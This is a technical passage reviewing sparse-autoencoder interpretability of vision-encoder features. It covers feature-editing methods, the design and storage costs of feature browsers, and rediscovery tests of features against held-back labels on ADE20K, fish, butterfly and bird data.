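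The third test compared a large whole strawberry with a large sliced one:

| Photograph | Feature 1511 | Feature 2314 |
|---|---|---|
| One large whole strawberry | 0.511 | 0.218 |
| One large sliced strawberry | 0.067 | 0.160 |

Slicing the strawberries cut feature 1511's activation by 87 per cent and feature 2314's by 27 per cent. If 1511 responded to any single large strawberry, its activation should have stayed high. Jensen concludes that 1511 is specific to single, large, whole strawberries and that 2314 responds to many small ones, whole or sliced.

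The first conclusion is better supported than the second. None of the tests used many small sliced strawberries, and 2314 was also moderately active on a single large strawberry, so it might be a more general strawberry feature that is strongest for groups. Even 1511 may not respond to wholeness itself, because slicing also exposes pale flesh, hides seeds and can remove the green top. Cutting off only the top, or recolouring the fruit, would help to separate these explanations.

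The count test has a similar weakness. Two 125-pixel strawberries can't fit side by side in a picture 224 pixels wide without overlapping, and a partly hidden strawberry is no longer whole. More photographs would also help, because a difference between two pictures may come from the lighting or the background.

The approach is strong because each guess gives a numerical prediction that could turn out wrong. But it requires a person's attention, and Jensen, who examined two features closely, notes that doing the same for twelve thousand would not be practical.

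### Editing the embedding and rebuilding the picture

Gu and colleagues automate part of this process. Their method, RecSAEI, changes a feature's activation in a photograph's patch embeddings, then uses a separately trained decoder to turn the edited embeddings back into an image, so the user can see how the photograph changes.

For a patch embedding x in which feature i has activation z_i and direction d_i, the edit is

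x′ = x + (γ − 1) z_i d_i.

Setting γ to 1 leaves the feature's contribution unchanged, 0 removes it, and 2 doubles it. Adding the change to the original embedding preserves whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct, whereas rebuilding the whole embedding with the SAE would bring its errors into the picture. Gu and colleagues edit only the smallest set of patches that accounts for 80 per cent of the feature's total activation, with a minimum of four.

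In one example, the images that activated a feature most and least suggested that it responded to pale tail feathers, but they were also consistent with a response to the tail's pose or to birds in flight. Raising the feature's activation made the tail whiter, which suggested that the feature responded to colour.

To see whether such pictures help, Gu and colleagues added them to the evidence in their guessing test. The table gives the percentage of correct guesses for DINOv3 features in four collections: two of birds, one of cars, and ImageNet.

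| Evidence about the feature | NABirds | CUB (birds) | Cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sentence based on the strongest images | 62.8 | 59.0 | 61.5 | 74.1 |
| Strongest images | 66.3 | 64.3 | 67.4 | 74.7 |
| Strongest images and edited pictures | 68.2 | 65.4 | 68.4 | 71.4 |
| Strongest and weakest images | 73.0 | 70.3 | 73.2 | 76.9 |
| Strongest and weakest images and edited pictures | 74.8 | 71.4 | 74.3 | 76.2 |

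The images that activated a feature least, which take almost no work to find, helped more than the edited pictures. The edited pictures still added one or two points in the bird and car collections, where many properties occur together, but they made the guesses worse on ImageNet. For someone building a browser, showing the weakly activating images is the obvious first step. Reconstructing images to make edited pictures is worth the effort mainly for collections of similar things.

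This test also used labels. Gu and colleagues excluded features that were active mostly on backgrounds. To locate the objects, they used marked outlines for the birds and cars, and a detector that was given the category names for ImageNet. The results therefore apply to features of the foreground objects, which people had already named.

#### Features of the class token

The decoder rebuilds pictures from patches alone, so editing the class token would not change the image. Gu and colleagues instead use gradients to trace a class-token feature's activation back to the patches. They pick the patch features that are both active and influential, combine their directions into one edit, and run the edited patches through the rest of the encoder.

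With enough patch features, 32 or more in the tests, this method changed the target feature more selectively than following the raw gradient, which soon ruined the picture. It also showed which patch features a whole-image feature depended on. One such feature depended on several, including some for colour and shape and one that indicated the presence of an object. Raising the activation of a feature trained on car photographs made the headlights taller and brighter in several cars.

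#### Checking the edits

An edited picture is good evidence of what a feature responds to only if the edit moved the feature as intended. Gu and colleagues checked this by running the rebuilt pictures through the encoder and SAE again. The feature had moved in the intended direction in 87.0 per cent of cases for class-token features, but in only 64.4 per cent for patch features. The failures could come from the SAE or from the image decoder, which may also add details that usually accompany the edited property. The check takes little time, and a browser could use it to leave out the edits that failed.

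## Building an explorer, from stored embeddings to browser

Testing one feature closely takes a lot of time, and a dictionary has thousands of features. A feature browser shortens the work by giving each feature a page with its exemplars, heatmaps and related features. Most of the computing happens before anyone opens the browser, when a program encodes a collection of images, trains a dictionary, records where each feature is active, and saves the results in files that a web page can load quickly.

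### Choosing an encoder, a layer and the images

The encoder limits what people can find and affects how they can search. With CLIP, a user could type a phrase and get the features whose directions are closest to it, although the matches are unreliable. DINOv2 and DINOv3 have no text encoder, so their users have to start from a photograph, a feature's number or a map.

The builder also has to choose a layer. SAE Explorer, an early browser from 2024, covers a CLIP dictionary of 65,536 features. Its builder used the class token to get features of the whole picture, and a late layer to get more abstract ones. Some of the features seemed to respond to France, taxidermy, pixelation or animals eating other animals. Patch embeddings would be better for studying small details. Trained dictionaries for every layer of some CLIP and DINO models are free to download, so a builder can compare layers before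 training anything.

A browser needs images for training the dictionary and for showing exemplars, and these can come from different collections. SAE Explorer used ImageNet for both. The exemplars for an "Italy" feature included many ambulances, and those for a "Harry Potter" feature included many bridges, which the builder blamed on ImageNet's selection of pictures. A biologist with a collection of microscope images would want exemplars from it. She might also need to train a new dictionary, since one trained on ImageNet may have no directions for the differences she cares about.

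### How much space the embeddings take

The storage needed is

bytes = images × vectors per image × numbers per vector × bytes per number.

Storing one embedding for each of ImageNet's 1,280,000 training images takes about 2 gigabytes, at 768 numbers per vector and two bytes per number. Storing 196 patch embeddings per image takes about 385 gigabytes. The downloadable dictionary *RA-SAE-DINOv2-32k* was trained on 261 vectors per image from the same set, which would take about 513 gigabytes at this precision.

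The image embeddings take up two gigabytes, which fits in a laptop's memory, so a builder can keep them all loaded, try several dictionary sizes and compare a query with every image directly. The patch embeddings don't fit, so the program has to read them from disk in pieces. It should also mix patches from many photographs in each training batch, because patches from the same photograph are often alike.

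Another option is to store nothing and encode the images again whenever training needs them. This makes sense for one pass through the data but not for many. Fel and colleagues trained their DINOv2 dictionary for 50 passes over 1.4 million images, which would have required 70 million image encodings. Storing only a random sample of patches avoids this repetition and takes less space than storing them all. Twenty per image would take about 39 gigabytes, though a sample could miss a small object that appears in only a few photographs.

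Once the dictionary is trained, the browser can work from the feature activations. In Fel and colleagues' dictionary, each vector has eight active features on average. Two bytes can hold a feature's number and another two can hold its activation, so eight features take 32 bytes, compared with 1,536 for the embedding. This reduces the storage needed from 513 gigabytes to less than 11. The builder could then delete the embeddings, but would have to encode the images again to train another dictionary or search by the original embeddings.

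### Indexing exemplars

To find exemplars, the program goes through the activations once and keeps a short list of the images that activate each feature most. A new image replaces the weakest one on the list if it activates the feature more strongly.

For patch features, the program first has to turn many activations into one score per image. Taking the highest patch activation favours small, strong details, such as one bright eye, while taking the average favours features that cover much of the picture. Ranking the patches themselves would be a mistake, because one photograph of a brick wall could fill the whole list.

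The index is small. Sixteen exemplars for each of 32,000 features make 512,000 entries, and a 16 × 16 heatmap for each entry, at one byte per patch, adds about 131 megabytes. The program can also save a random sample of images with moderate and weak activations, which takes little extra space and helps people avoid interpreting a feature too narrowly.

Better heatmaps take far more computation. For DINOv2 features with misleading heatmaps, Fel and colleagues also mapped which parts of an image cause a feature's activation. They hid random parts of the image and measured how the activation changed, which took 8,000 encoder runs per map. Making one map for every feature would take 256 million runs, 200 times as many as encoding ImageNet's training set once. A browser could instead compute a map only when a user asks for it.

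### Counting which features occur together

The next step is to count how often two features are active together. For a patch dictionary, "together" can mean in the same patch or in the same image. In a photo of a zebra on grass, stripes and fur appear in the same patches, while the zebra and the grass beside it appear only in the same image. The builder has to choose one meaning and tell the user which it is.

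Raw counts favour features that are active nearly everywhere. A simple correction is

c_ij = n_ij / √(n_i n_j),

where n_i is the number of images with feature i active and n_ij the number with both i and j active. Suppose that, among 50,000 images, a gull feature is active in 100, a beach feature in 400 and a sky feature in 40,000. Gull and beach share 60 images, and gull and sky share 80. By raw count, sky is the closer companion. But four fifths of all images activate the sky feature, so 80 is what chance would give. The corrected scores are 60/200 = 0.3 for beach and 80/2,000 = 0.04 for sky.

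A dictionary of 32,000 features has about 512 million pairs, too many to send to a web page. Most pairs are of no interest, so the program can keep only the few strongest links for each feature.

### Placing features by direction or by co-activation

Each point on a feature map is a feature, not an image. UMAP can place the features by how similar their dictionary directions are or by how often they are active together, and the two maps can look very different.

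Suppose the gull feature's direction has a cosine of 0.8 with an owl feature's direction and 0 with the beach feature's, and no image in the collection activates both gull and owl. A map based on direction puts gulls near owls because the encoder represents them similarly, which suits someone looking for variants of a feature. A map based on co-activation puts gulls near beaches because they appear in the same pictures, which suits someone who wants to know what a feature usually appears with.

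The direction map depends only on the dictionary, so it stays the same when the builder changes the images in the browser. The co-activation map also depends on the image collection, so gulls might end up near owls if the collection consists of photographs of an aviary.

In the DINOv2 dictionary, similarity in direction accounts for only about 8 per cent of the variation in co-activation. When Fel and colleagues drew the strongest co-activation links on a direction map, the lines tangled across the whole map, and they found no clearly separate groups in the co-activation statistics. If a co-activation map showed sharply separated islands, UMAP would be the first cause to suspect.

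There is stronger evidence for one cluster on the direction map. Fel and colleagues used linear probes to find the features that mattered most for outlining objects. The top 50 all followed the edges of objects and formed a tight group on the map. UMAP can exaggerate groups, but the features most important for this task also had more similar directions than random ones did in the full 768-dimensional space. The probes that picked out these features used labels, although the map itself did not.

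Direction maps separate opposite features, such as those for white and black shirts, although a person would call them two ends of one scale. Each feature's page in the browser could list the features that have the most negative cosines with it.

### Search, filters and a page for each feature

One of the most natural ways to narrow a list of thousands of features is to start from a photograph. The program encodes it, runs the SAE and lists the active features from strongest to weakest. In *Playing with Vision Embeddings*, a photograph of the Golden Gate Bridge activated 14 features of the DINOv3 dictionary. The strongest, at 0.464, seemed to be specific to that bridge, and the next was at 0.179. Users can click on a feature to find other photographs that share that single property, which whole-image search doesn't allow.

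The sort order of the features affects what people notice first. In the DINOv2 dictionary, features that are rarely active tend to activate more strongly when they are. Sorting by average strength therefore puts rare features first, while sorting by frequency puts common ones first, starting with the three that only indicate a patch's position.

A more specialized filter measures how a feature's activation is spread over the token positions. If p_t is the share at position t, the entropy is

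H = −Σ_t p_t log₂ p_t.

A feature spread evenly over all 261 positions has an entropy of about 8 bits. A feature equally active on the four registers and nowhere else has 2 bits, and one active only on the class token has 0. Filtering for low entropy finds features tied to particular positions without using labels.

Another filter does use class labels. SAE Explorer's builder calculated the entropy of the ImageNet classes among the images that activated each feature, which is 0 if all the images come from one class. This helped him distinguish meaningful features from a very large group that were rarely active and seemed to respond at random. But a feature for rain or motion blur appears in many classes, so it also scores high. A browser that hid every high-scoring feature would favour those that resemble ImageNet classes, even if the dictionary had been trained without labels.

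The feature's page can then show the saved evidence: strong, middling and weak exemplars with heatmaps, features with similar or opposite directions, features often active with it, and its frequency. If the feature has a name, the page should also show where the name came from.

Each page should also identify the version of the dictionary. The Kempner Institute's *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-Language Model Embedding Spaces* reports that rare, specific features can change drastically when someone retrains an SAE with a different seed or a different mix of images and text. After retraining, feature 1511 may no longer respond to strawberries, and a user's notes on it would no longer apply. Someone looking for the unexpected is also most likely to write notes about rare features.

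### What existing browsers let people do

The Kempner Institute's *DinoVision* (2025) is the most complete example of a browser for a whole dictionary. Its documentation describes a UMAP map of the 32,000 DINOv2 features that places features with similar directions near each other. Larger points mark features that are active more often and more strongly, and lines connect features that often occur together. Clicking a point opens example images with heatmaps, including separate squares for the class token and the registers. A user can also enter a feature's number or open a tab of co-occurring features. The coordinates and links come from a precomputed file, so the web page only has to draw them.

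Jensen's map in *Playing with Vision Embeddings* places features by co-activation on ImageNet's validation images. It shows each feature as a picture generated from its direction, rather than as a dot, so a user can scan the map without clicking. To make room for the pictures, Jensen used only 2,500 of the strongest features out of 12,288 and placed them on a grid of 120 × 120 cells. The grid keeps the pictures from overlapping but adds some distortion beyond what UMAP already introduces. Another page shows the features missing from the map.

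*VisualScratchpad* (Lim, Choi and colleagues, 2026) combines a browser with a model that answers questions about images. The tool, released in March 2026, has a direction map of 32,768 CLIP features and panels for running, inspecting and changing the model. It ranks a photograph's features by how much they matter to a word in the answer. For each feature, it multiplies the activation in each patch by the word's attention to that patch, then adds up the results.

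For example, suppose an image has four patches. A wall feature has an activation of 1 in three of them, and a glove feature has an activation of 2 in the fourth. Averaged over the image, wall scores 0.75 and glove 0.5. If the word's attention is 0.7 on the glove patch and 0.1 on each wall patch, weighting by attention gives glove 1.4 and wall 0.3.

The user can then switch features off and see whether the answer changes. Switching off one feature may have little effect, because related features can represent the same concept. Lim and colleagues therefore take the top 20 features for each word and group those with similar scores across the words, so the user can switch off a whole group at once.

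*DisParQ* (Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues, October 2026) builds its dictionary differently, assigning each patch to exactly one of 1,024 concepts, with at most 16 concepts per image. It uses no class labels or text in training. A browser can therefore show one map of an image, divided into regions such as head, wing and tail, instead of many overlapping heatmaps. Each concept also has attributes that record how it varies, so a page for "wheel" could sort the wheels by type. Pardyl and colleagues provide a website with visualizations of the dictionary and mention searching by part and appearance as future work. The drawback is that a patch can't belong to two concepts, such as striped and furry, as it can with an SAE.

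The table compares the four browsers that use SAEs.

| Browser | Embeddings | Features | Map | Distinctive function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE Explorer | CLIP, class token | 65,536 | None at launch | Guessing an image from its features |
| DinoVision | DINOv2, all tokens | 32,000 | By direction | Links between features that occur together |
| Jensen's map | DINOv3, class token | 12,288 (2,500 on the map) | By co-activation | A generated picture for each feature |
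| VisualScratchpad | CLIP, patches | 32,768 | By direction | Switching features off to test an answer |

The documented functions of these tools make little use of class names. DinoVision's documentation lists no class names or class filter, and its data file has no field for either. Jensen names a few features, and some of those names match ImageNet classes. VisualScratchpad can classify an image as CLIP does, by comparing it with a list of class names, but this function is separate from its map.

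### Whether the tools help people find things

SAE Explorer includes a game in which players see the active features of a hidden image and try to guess what it shows. The game is a better demonstration than a page of hand-picked features, because the hidden image determines which features appear. Its builder presented it as a demonstration, however, not a scored experiment. Players could also guess correctly from a single feature, such as "tennis" when the exemplars for the strongest feature all show tennis players. A stricter test would have players pick the hidden image from several similar ones, and compare their results with those of players who saw only the hidden image's nearest neighbours.

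Fel and colleagues found hundreds of DINOv2 features that nobody had specified in advance and that are active only on registers. They found them by calculating the entropy of each feature's activation across token positions, then looking at the images for features with low entropy. This supports combining a filter with exemplars, which a browser can offer, but it doesn't show that people exploring DinoVision would have found the same features.

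Lim and colleagues support VisualScratchpad with three case studies. In one, a model wrongly answered that an elderly person with a walker was sitting. Features for wheelchairs and sitting were active, and removing them changed the answer to "standing". In another, the model described an ambiguous drawing as a duck, and weakening the duck features while strengthening the rabbit features made it describe a rabbit. These cases show that the features affect the answers, but not that they caused the original mistakes. When a question offers only sitting and standing, removing the sitting features could easily lead to the other answer. Removing equally active but unrelated features would be a useful comparison.

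In the third case, the model answered that a cup was on a surface when it was on a gloved hand. Glove features were active, and the model answered correctly when the question mentioned "a hand with a mitten", but that wording also hinted at the answer. All three cases show what the tool's makers could do with it, and new users might find it harder.

*Concept splatters* (Grossmann, Gröller and Waldner, 2022) describes a browser that shows a UMAP map of image embeddings, but replaces the thousands of dots with outlines of the areas where each category is dense. The categories come from class labels arranged in a hierarchy, so a user can start with "animal" and narrow it to "dog". Grossmann and colleagues watched four people use the browser, each exploring a collection for about 45 minutes while thinking aloud. A data science student, a science communicator and a researcher in multimedia retrieval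 explored ImageNet, and a plant scientist explored photographs of flowers.

The science communicator noticed a small, separate group of fish held by people, which matches a known fault in which networks learn to recognize some fish partly by the hands holding them. The retrieval researcher found mislabelled pictures where cats and dogs overlapped, and learned that ImageNet has far more dogs than he had realized. The plant scientist quickly spotted an error in the plant hierarchy, which the researchers then fixed. Participants also had problems. One became disoriented when the program recomputed the map for a selection and the distances changed.

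This is evidence that a map with example images can help people notice errors, including people with little training in machine learning. But there were only four of them, and no comparison group used a folder of images or an ordinary similarity search. Their explanations, such as that whales and standing stones share a texture, remained guesses. Many of their discoveries came from comparing the map with the labels, which isn't possible in a collection without labels. Grossmann and colleagues called for controlled studies to find out which parts of the tool help.

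In a much larger study, Pardyl and colleagues tested whether their concepts were consistent and recognizable by having 120 people judge them, but they did not test whether a browser helped anyone explore. The case that DinoVision and similar browsers are useful therefore rests mostly on plausible design and examples from their makers.

For a fairer test, researchers would hide several known patterns in a collection, such as a watermark on some photographs or a camera fault on others. One group would look for them with a feature browser and another with similarity search and an ordinary map. The researchers would record how many of the patterns each group found, how long it took and how many false patterns it reported. The number of false patterns matters because a browser with 32,000 pages gives its users many chances to see a pattern that isn't there.

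## Testing discovered features against held-back labels

Researchers can use a rediscovery test to find out whether a method discovers real patterns. They run the method on images that people have already labeled, without giving it the labels, and then check which of the labeled features it found.

The main example is a study of open-ended discovery that Stevens and colleagues first released in November 2025. They trained SAEs with 16,384 features on 100 million DINOv3 patch embeddings of ImageNet images. They tested the features against the classes outlined in ADE20K images, such as person, road and toilet. Training used no ADE20K images, so the features also had to carry over to a new collection.

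### Scoring one feature at a time

For each class and each feature, Stevens and colleagues fit a logistic probe with a single input:

p = σ(w z_i + b), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

Here z_i is the feature's activation on a patch, and p is the predicted probability that the patch belongs to the class. An ordinary linear probe could combine all 1,024 numbers in the embedding, but this one uses only z_i, so it succeeds only if one feature follows the class by itself. Stevens and colleagues consider this strictness appropriate because people browse a dictionary one feature at a time.

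The test covers 151 classes, one more than the usual 150, so it takes about 2.5 million probes. Each class is matched to the feature whose probe has the lowest loss. Three scores measure how good the matches are.

Average precision (AP) measures how well a match separates its class from everything else. A program sorts all the patches by the probe's score, from highest to lowest, and goes down the list. At each patch in the class, it records the share of patches so far that are in the class. AP is the average of these shares. If a class has two patches and they come first and third, AP is (1 + 2/3)/2 = 0.83. A random order gives an AP roughly equal to the class's share of all patches. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of AP over all classes.

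Purity is the share of a feature's 16 most strongly activating patches that have the same label. If 12 of the 16 are road, purity is 0.75. Because purity is calculated from only these 16 patches, a feature can have perfect purity and still miss nearly all the road in the collection. Coverage is the share of classes whose match has an AP of at least 0.3.

### Results on ADE20K

The table compares SAEs with three older methods. SemiNMF is a relative of PCA that allows only positive weights. The plain SAE appears twice because its scores are lower in the revised version of the paper than in the first.

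| Method | mAP | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| k-means | 0.031 | 0.026 |
| PCA | 0.093 | 0.079 |
| SemiNMF | 0.088 | 0.079 |
| Plain SAE, first version | 0.313 | 0.417 |
| Plain SAE, revised version | 0.224 | 0.264 |
| Matryoshka SAE | 0.319 | 0.450 |

Even on the lower figures, the plain SAE has more than twice the mAP of PCA and seven times that of k-means. The best "person" cluster from k-means was active on roads. PCA had a component for people, but it often covered only part of the person.

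The first version of the paper reports that Matryoshka training, which makes the earliest features the most general, increased coverage by 7.9 per cent relative to the plain SAE. Coverage rose from 0.417 to 0.450, a gain of 3.3 percentage points, or five more classes out of 151. The same Matryoshka score would be almost 19 points above the revised plain SAE, so the benefit depends heavily on which plain SAE is the baseline.

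Purity gives a different ranking. K-means scores 0.795, which is above the revised plain SAE's 0.748 and just below the Matryoshka SAE's 0.808.

Reconstruction error doesn't predict how well a dictionary's features match the held-back labels. On ADE20K patches, the normalised error was 0.211 for the revised plain SAE, 0.352 for PCA, 0.618 for k-means and 0.702 for the Matryoshka SAE, which used only 6.5 active features per patch on average. Despite having the highest error, the Matryoshka SAE matched people's classes best, with an mAP ten times that of k-means.

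Stevens and colleagues could avoid that mistake because they had labels. They trained SAEs with 24 combinations of learning rate and sparsity penalty and kept the one with the lowest probe loss on ADE20K's training images. They therefore used the labels to choose the dictionary, though not to train it. A biologist with an unlabelled collection would have to choose some other way, and might end up with a worse dictionary than these scores suggest.

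### Whether the comparison with k-means is fair

K-means used 16,384 clusters to match the number of SAE features, or about 108 per class, and assigned each patch to exactly one cluster. If clusters and classes were all of equal size, a cluster containing only road would still hold less than 1 per cent of the road patches. Its probe would rank those patches first and leave the rest in no particular order, for an AP of about 0.016. The measured mAP of 0.031 is therefore no lower than expected from perfectly clean clusters.

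To reach the coverage threshold, one cluster would have to hold nearly a third of a class. SAE features don't have this limit, because a patch can activate one feature for furniture, another for chairs and a third for wood. K-means with a few hundred clusters would have been a fairer comparison, but Stevens and colleagues kept the number of clusters fixed, even though they varied the number of components for PCA.

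Browsing would be harder because a user would find road split into a hundred pieces. But the high purity suggests that each piece contains little besides road, and a program could merge them.

In a rediscovery test by Pardyl and colleagues, exclusive groups did better than SAEs. The test used DINOv2 embeddings of photographs from PartImageNet, which has masks for 40 kinds of object part. One of their scores, the adjusted Rand index, measures how well two groupings agree on which pairs of locations belong together, scaled so that 0 is chance and 100 is perfect agreement. Their own *DisParQ*, which has 1,024 exclusive concepts, scored 62.3. ProtoQuant, which learns 2,048 prototypes, scored 56.3 in its label-free form, and the best of three SAEs scored 36.0.

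This index favours methods that put each location in one group, while the single-feature probe favours methods that allow overlaps. Pardyl and colleagues also kept only the 16 strongest SAE features per image for this test. Which kind of method scores higher seems to depend at least as much on the number of groups and the choice of score as on how well each method finds structure.

### Which encoder and which layer

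Stevens and colleagues repeated the ADE20K test with three sizes of DINOv3, using Matryoshka SAEs of the same width. The mAP was 0.203 for the small model, 0.312 for the base model and 0.319 for the large one. The choice of layer affected mAP more than the change from the base to the large model did. In the large model, mAP rose from 0.076 at layer 14 to 0.267 at layer 22 and 0.319 at layer 24, the last layer.

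Later layers and larger models were harder to reconstruct, so reconstruction was again a misleading guide to feature quality. The comparison between model sizes isn't clean, though, because training on longer embeddings takes more computation and the selected SAEs had about 95, 90 and 6.5 active features per patch. All three encoders learned from the same larger teacher, so Stevens and colleagues suspect that the encoders contain the same concepts but differ in how easily an SAE can separate them.

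The last layer's advantage applies to the kinds of things labeled in ADE20K. A collection with labels for textures or edges might give a different result.

### Fish anatomy and butterfly wings

For a test closer to biology, Stevens and colleagues trained a Matryoshka SAE on 56,300 fish photographs from the FishVista collection. They checked its features against outlines of ten body parts in 4,600 other photographs. The mAP was 0.610, purity was 0.931, and nine of the ten parts passed the coverage threshold.

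These scores are much higher than those on ADE20K, but fish photographs resemble one another, and the SAE was trained and tested on the same kind of image. With only ten parts, each can also cover a larger share of the patches, which raises the AP expected by chance. For a part that covered 30 per cent of all patches, a random ranking would pass the coverage threshold.

The SAE recovered common parts more reliably than rare ones. Chance explains some of this difference, but Stevens and colleagues take it as a warning that rare structures may need more data, targeted sampling or new training methods. This is a problem for discovery because structures that experts have overlooked may well be rare.

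The revised paper adds a test on *Heliconius* butterflies. Two species, *H. erato* and *H. melpomene*, mimic each other's wing patterns, and experts tell the lookalikes apart by small diagnostic traits. Stevens and colleagues trained SAEs on photographs of the butterflies and ranked the features by how well each one separated a mimic pair. They took a feature's highest activation in each photograph and computed

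selectivity = 2 |U/(n₁n₂) − 0.5|.

With n₁ photographs of one subspecies and n₂ of the other, U is the number of pairs, one photograph from each, in which the feature is stronger on the first subspecies. Selectivity ranges from 0 for chance to 1 for perfect separation. With three photographs of each subspecies there are nine pairs, and if the feature is stronger on the first in eight of them, selectivity is 2 × |8/9 − 0.5| = 0.78.

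For several mimic pairs, some of the top-ranked features matched known diagnostic traits. The ranking requires subspecies labels to choose which features to show, but nobody had to mark or name the traits. A biologist would do something similar with two populations whose differences are still unknown.

It also shows how easily a long list of features can mislead. Suppose there were only five photographs of each subspecies. There are 252 ways to split ten photographs into two groups of five, and two of those splits count as perfect separation. A feature unrelated to the subspecies would therefore score 1 with probability 2/252, or 0.8 per cent, and about 130 of 16,384 such features would do so by chance. A biologist would need to check the top features on photographs not used in the ranking.

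### Matching features to attributes

All these scores measure whether a feature and a label occur together. A feature that responds to tennis courts will match the label "sports ball" quite well if most of the balls in a collection are tennis balls. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) look for such cases by changing one thing in a picture and checking whether the right features respond.

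They begin by matching features to annotations. They train SAEs on whole-image embeddings from CLIP and DINOv2, using CUB, a set of bird photographs with 312 annotated attributes, and COCO, a set of everyday scenes with 80 labelled kinds of object. They treat each feature as either active or inactive on an image and compare it with an attribute using the F₁ score,

F₁ = 2PR/(P + R).

P is the share of images activating the feature that also have the attribute, and R is the share of images with the attribute that also activate the feature.

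Because an SAE may split one attribute between several features, Klotz and colleagues also match small groups of features to each attribute. Suppose ten images show a striped belly, and feature A is active on six of them and on nothing else. Its precision is 1 and its recall is 0.6, so its F₁ is 2 × 1 × 0.6/1.6 = 0.75. The program removes those six images and looks for the feature that best fits the remaining four. If feature B is active on three of them and on one wrong image, A and B together are active on ten images, nine of them correct, and F₁ rises to 0.9. The program stops when adding another feature no longer helps, and in the main tests it uses at most three.

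Larger dictionaries have more chances to match a label by luck, and even an untrained SAE matches better as it grows. Klotz and colleagues therefore subtract the score of an untrained SAE. A similar correction would be useful in the ADE20K test, where each class could match any of 16,384 features.

Groups matched the attributes better than single features did, but every SAE scored well below linear probes trained on the same embeddings. So the embeddings contain information about the attributes that the SAEs don't isolate in one feature, or even in three.

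### Pairs of pictures that differ in one attribute

To test the matches, Klotz and colleagues built two sets of paired images with Flux2, an image-editing model. For synCUB, the model changed one attribute of a bird, such as its breast pattern, which might go from solid to spotted, and kept the pose and background. For synCOCO, it removed one kind of object from a scene. After checking, they kept 2,933 bird pairs and 2,534 scene pairs.

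Some faulty edits remain. The reviewers rejected 10.7 per cent of the bird pairs they rechecked after an automatic filter had passed them. For synCOCO, they checked every pair by eye and rejected 36.1 per cent of those that had passed the filter, mostly because part of the object remained.

The Targeted Attribute Perturbation Alignment Score, or TAPAScore, measures whether the matched features switch on and off as they should. Let a(x) be 1 if any feature matched to the added attribute is active on image x, and 0 otherwise. Let r(x) be the same for the removed attribute. With x as the original and x̂ as the edited image,

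TAPAScore = mean of [a(x̂) − a(x)] − mean of [r(x̂) − r(x)].

Suppose a solid breast becomes spotted in 100 pairs. If the features for "spotted" switch on in 40 pairs and off in 5, the first mean is 0.35. If the features for "solid" switch on in 10 pairs and off in 30, the second mean is −0.20. Subtracting the second from the first gives a score of 0.55. The highest possible score is 2 for such swaps but 1 on synCOCO, which has only removals, so scores on the two sets aren't comparable. The score also ignores how strongly a feature is active, so a feature that falls from 0.9 to 0.1 still counts as active.

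Trained SAEs scored clearly above zero, while untrained SAEs and random activations scored near zero. Some commonly used scores, including one that needs no annotations, barely distinguished trained SAEs from untrained ones.

Klotz and colleagues also checked features matched to attributes that the edit should not have changed. On average, these features switched in 12 per cent of cases on synCOCO and 21 per cent on synCUB. Klotz and colleagues consider these rates low, but one in five is a lot for attributes that should have stayed the same. Faulty edits may explain some of the switching.

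### When a larger dictionary does worse

Klotz and colleagues tested dictionaries of 128 to 4,096 features. With TopK SAEs on CLIP embeddings of birds, the matching score rose up to 2,048 features, while TAPAScore peaked early and then fell sharply. The larger dictionaries had features that occurred together with the attributes but didn't respond when the attributes changed. On COCO, TAPAScore fell in the larger dictionaries for three of the four kinds of SAE, even though the matching score had improved or levelled off.

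The declines were milder with DINOv2 embeddings, and the Matryoshka SAE on birds did best at the largest dictionary sizes. Klotz and colleagues recommend moderately sized dictionaries, but their largest is a quarter the size of the one Stevens and colleagues used, and the bird collection is small. For two kinds of SAE, reconstruction of new bird images got worse as the dictionary grew, which Klotz and colleagues attribute to overfitting. A dictionary of 16,384 features trained on 100 million patches may behave differently.

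On synCUB, SAEs with better matches to labels also tended to have a higher TAPAScore. On synCOCO, the correlation was close to zero for groups of features and negative for single features. A good match with labels is therefore weak evidence that a feature responds to the labelled thing. The ADE20K test is less exposed to this problem because a feature has to be active on the right patches, not just in the right photograph. But DINOv3 mixes information between patches, so context can influence the result.

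Klotz and colleagues also found mismatches by eye. The features matched to "orange upperparts" were active on birds that were orange underneath, so they seemed to respond to the colour and not its location. Rarity was a problem for purple underparts, as it was for the fish. Few birds in the collection have them, and none of the four strongest images showed them.

### From known concepts to unknown ones

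A rediscovery test covers only things that people have labelled, and these tend to be common, distinct and easy to name. The results for rare fish parts and purple underparts suggest that SAEs do worse on the kinds of pattern that people are most likely to have missed.

The tests also leave most of the dictionary unexamined. A coverage of 0.450 means that 68 classes have a reasonable match, so the tests provide evidence for at most 68 of the 16,384 features. The others may be meaningful, or they may be accidents of training.

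Labels can also make good features look bad. Huang and colleagues point out that some visual concepts have no everyday name, such as the piece of wall between a vent and a door. A feature that found exactly these pieces would get a low AP for "wall", because it would miss nearly all other pieces of wall. So a feature that matches no label could be a discovery or noise, and we can't tell which from the labels.

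Stevens and colleagues accept most of this and call rediscovery a "methodological prerequisite" for discovery. If an SAE couldn't find dorsal fins, nobody would have reason to trust its unnamed features. The researchers also say that experts must validate whatever the method suggests. This is a sound defence of the test, but it means that each new feature needs its own evidence, such as a correct prediction about new specimens.

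### A tissue pattern that later studies supported

SAE features already have practical uses in biology. *Automatic Image-Level Morphological Trait Annotation for Organismal Images* (2026) uses them to build a dataset of bodily traits from photographs of organisms, which can help models tell similar species apart. Better species recognition would show that the traits are useful, but not that any are new to biologists.

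The closest example to a confirmed discovery comes from cancer research and used clusters of embeddings instead of an SAE. In 2021, *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning* examined a network that scores tumour slides for survival, and clustered image embeddings of the tissue into 200 features. Together, these features explained 73 per cent of the variation in the network's scores in one set of patients and 80 per cent in another. The leading feature was small clusters of tumour cells mixed with substantial fat.

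Two years later, *Predicting lymph node metastasis from primary tumor histology and clinicopathologic factors* (2023) used similar clusters to study the spread of colorectal cancer. The cluster most strongly associated with spread to the lymph nodes contained fat and inflammatory cells, with occasional tumour cells. Another group, Brockmoeller and colleagues, had recently found that inflamed fat predicted such spread in tumours at an earlier stage. The 2023 study says these findings and the earlier tumour-and-fat feature corroborate one another. Reitsam, Grosser and colleagues (2024) examined the interaction between tumour and fat cells as a possible marker of the disease in *Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker*.

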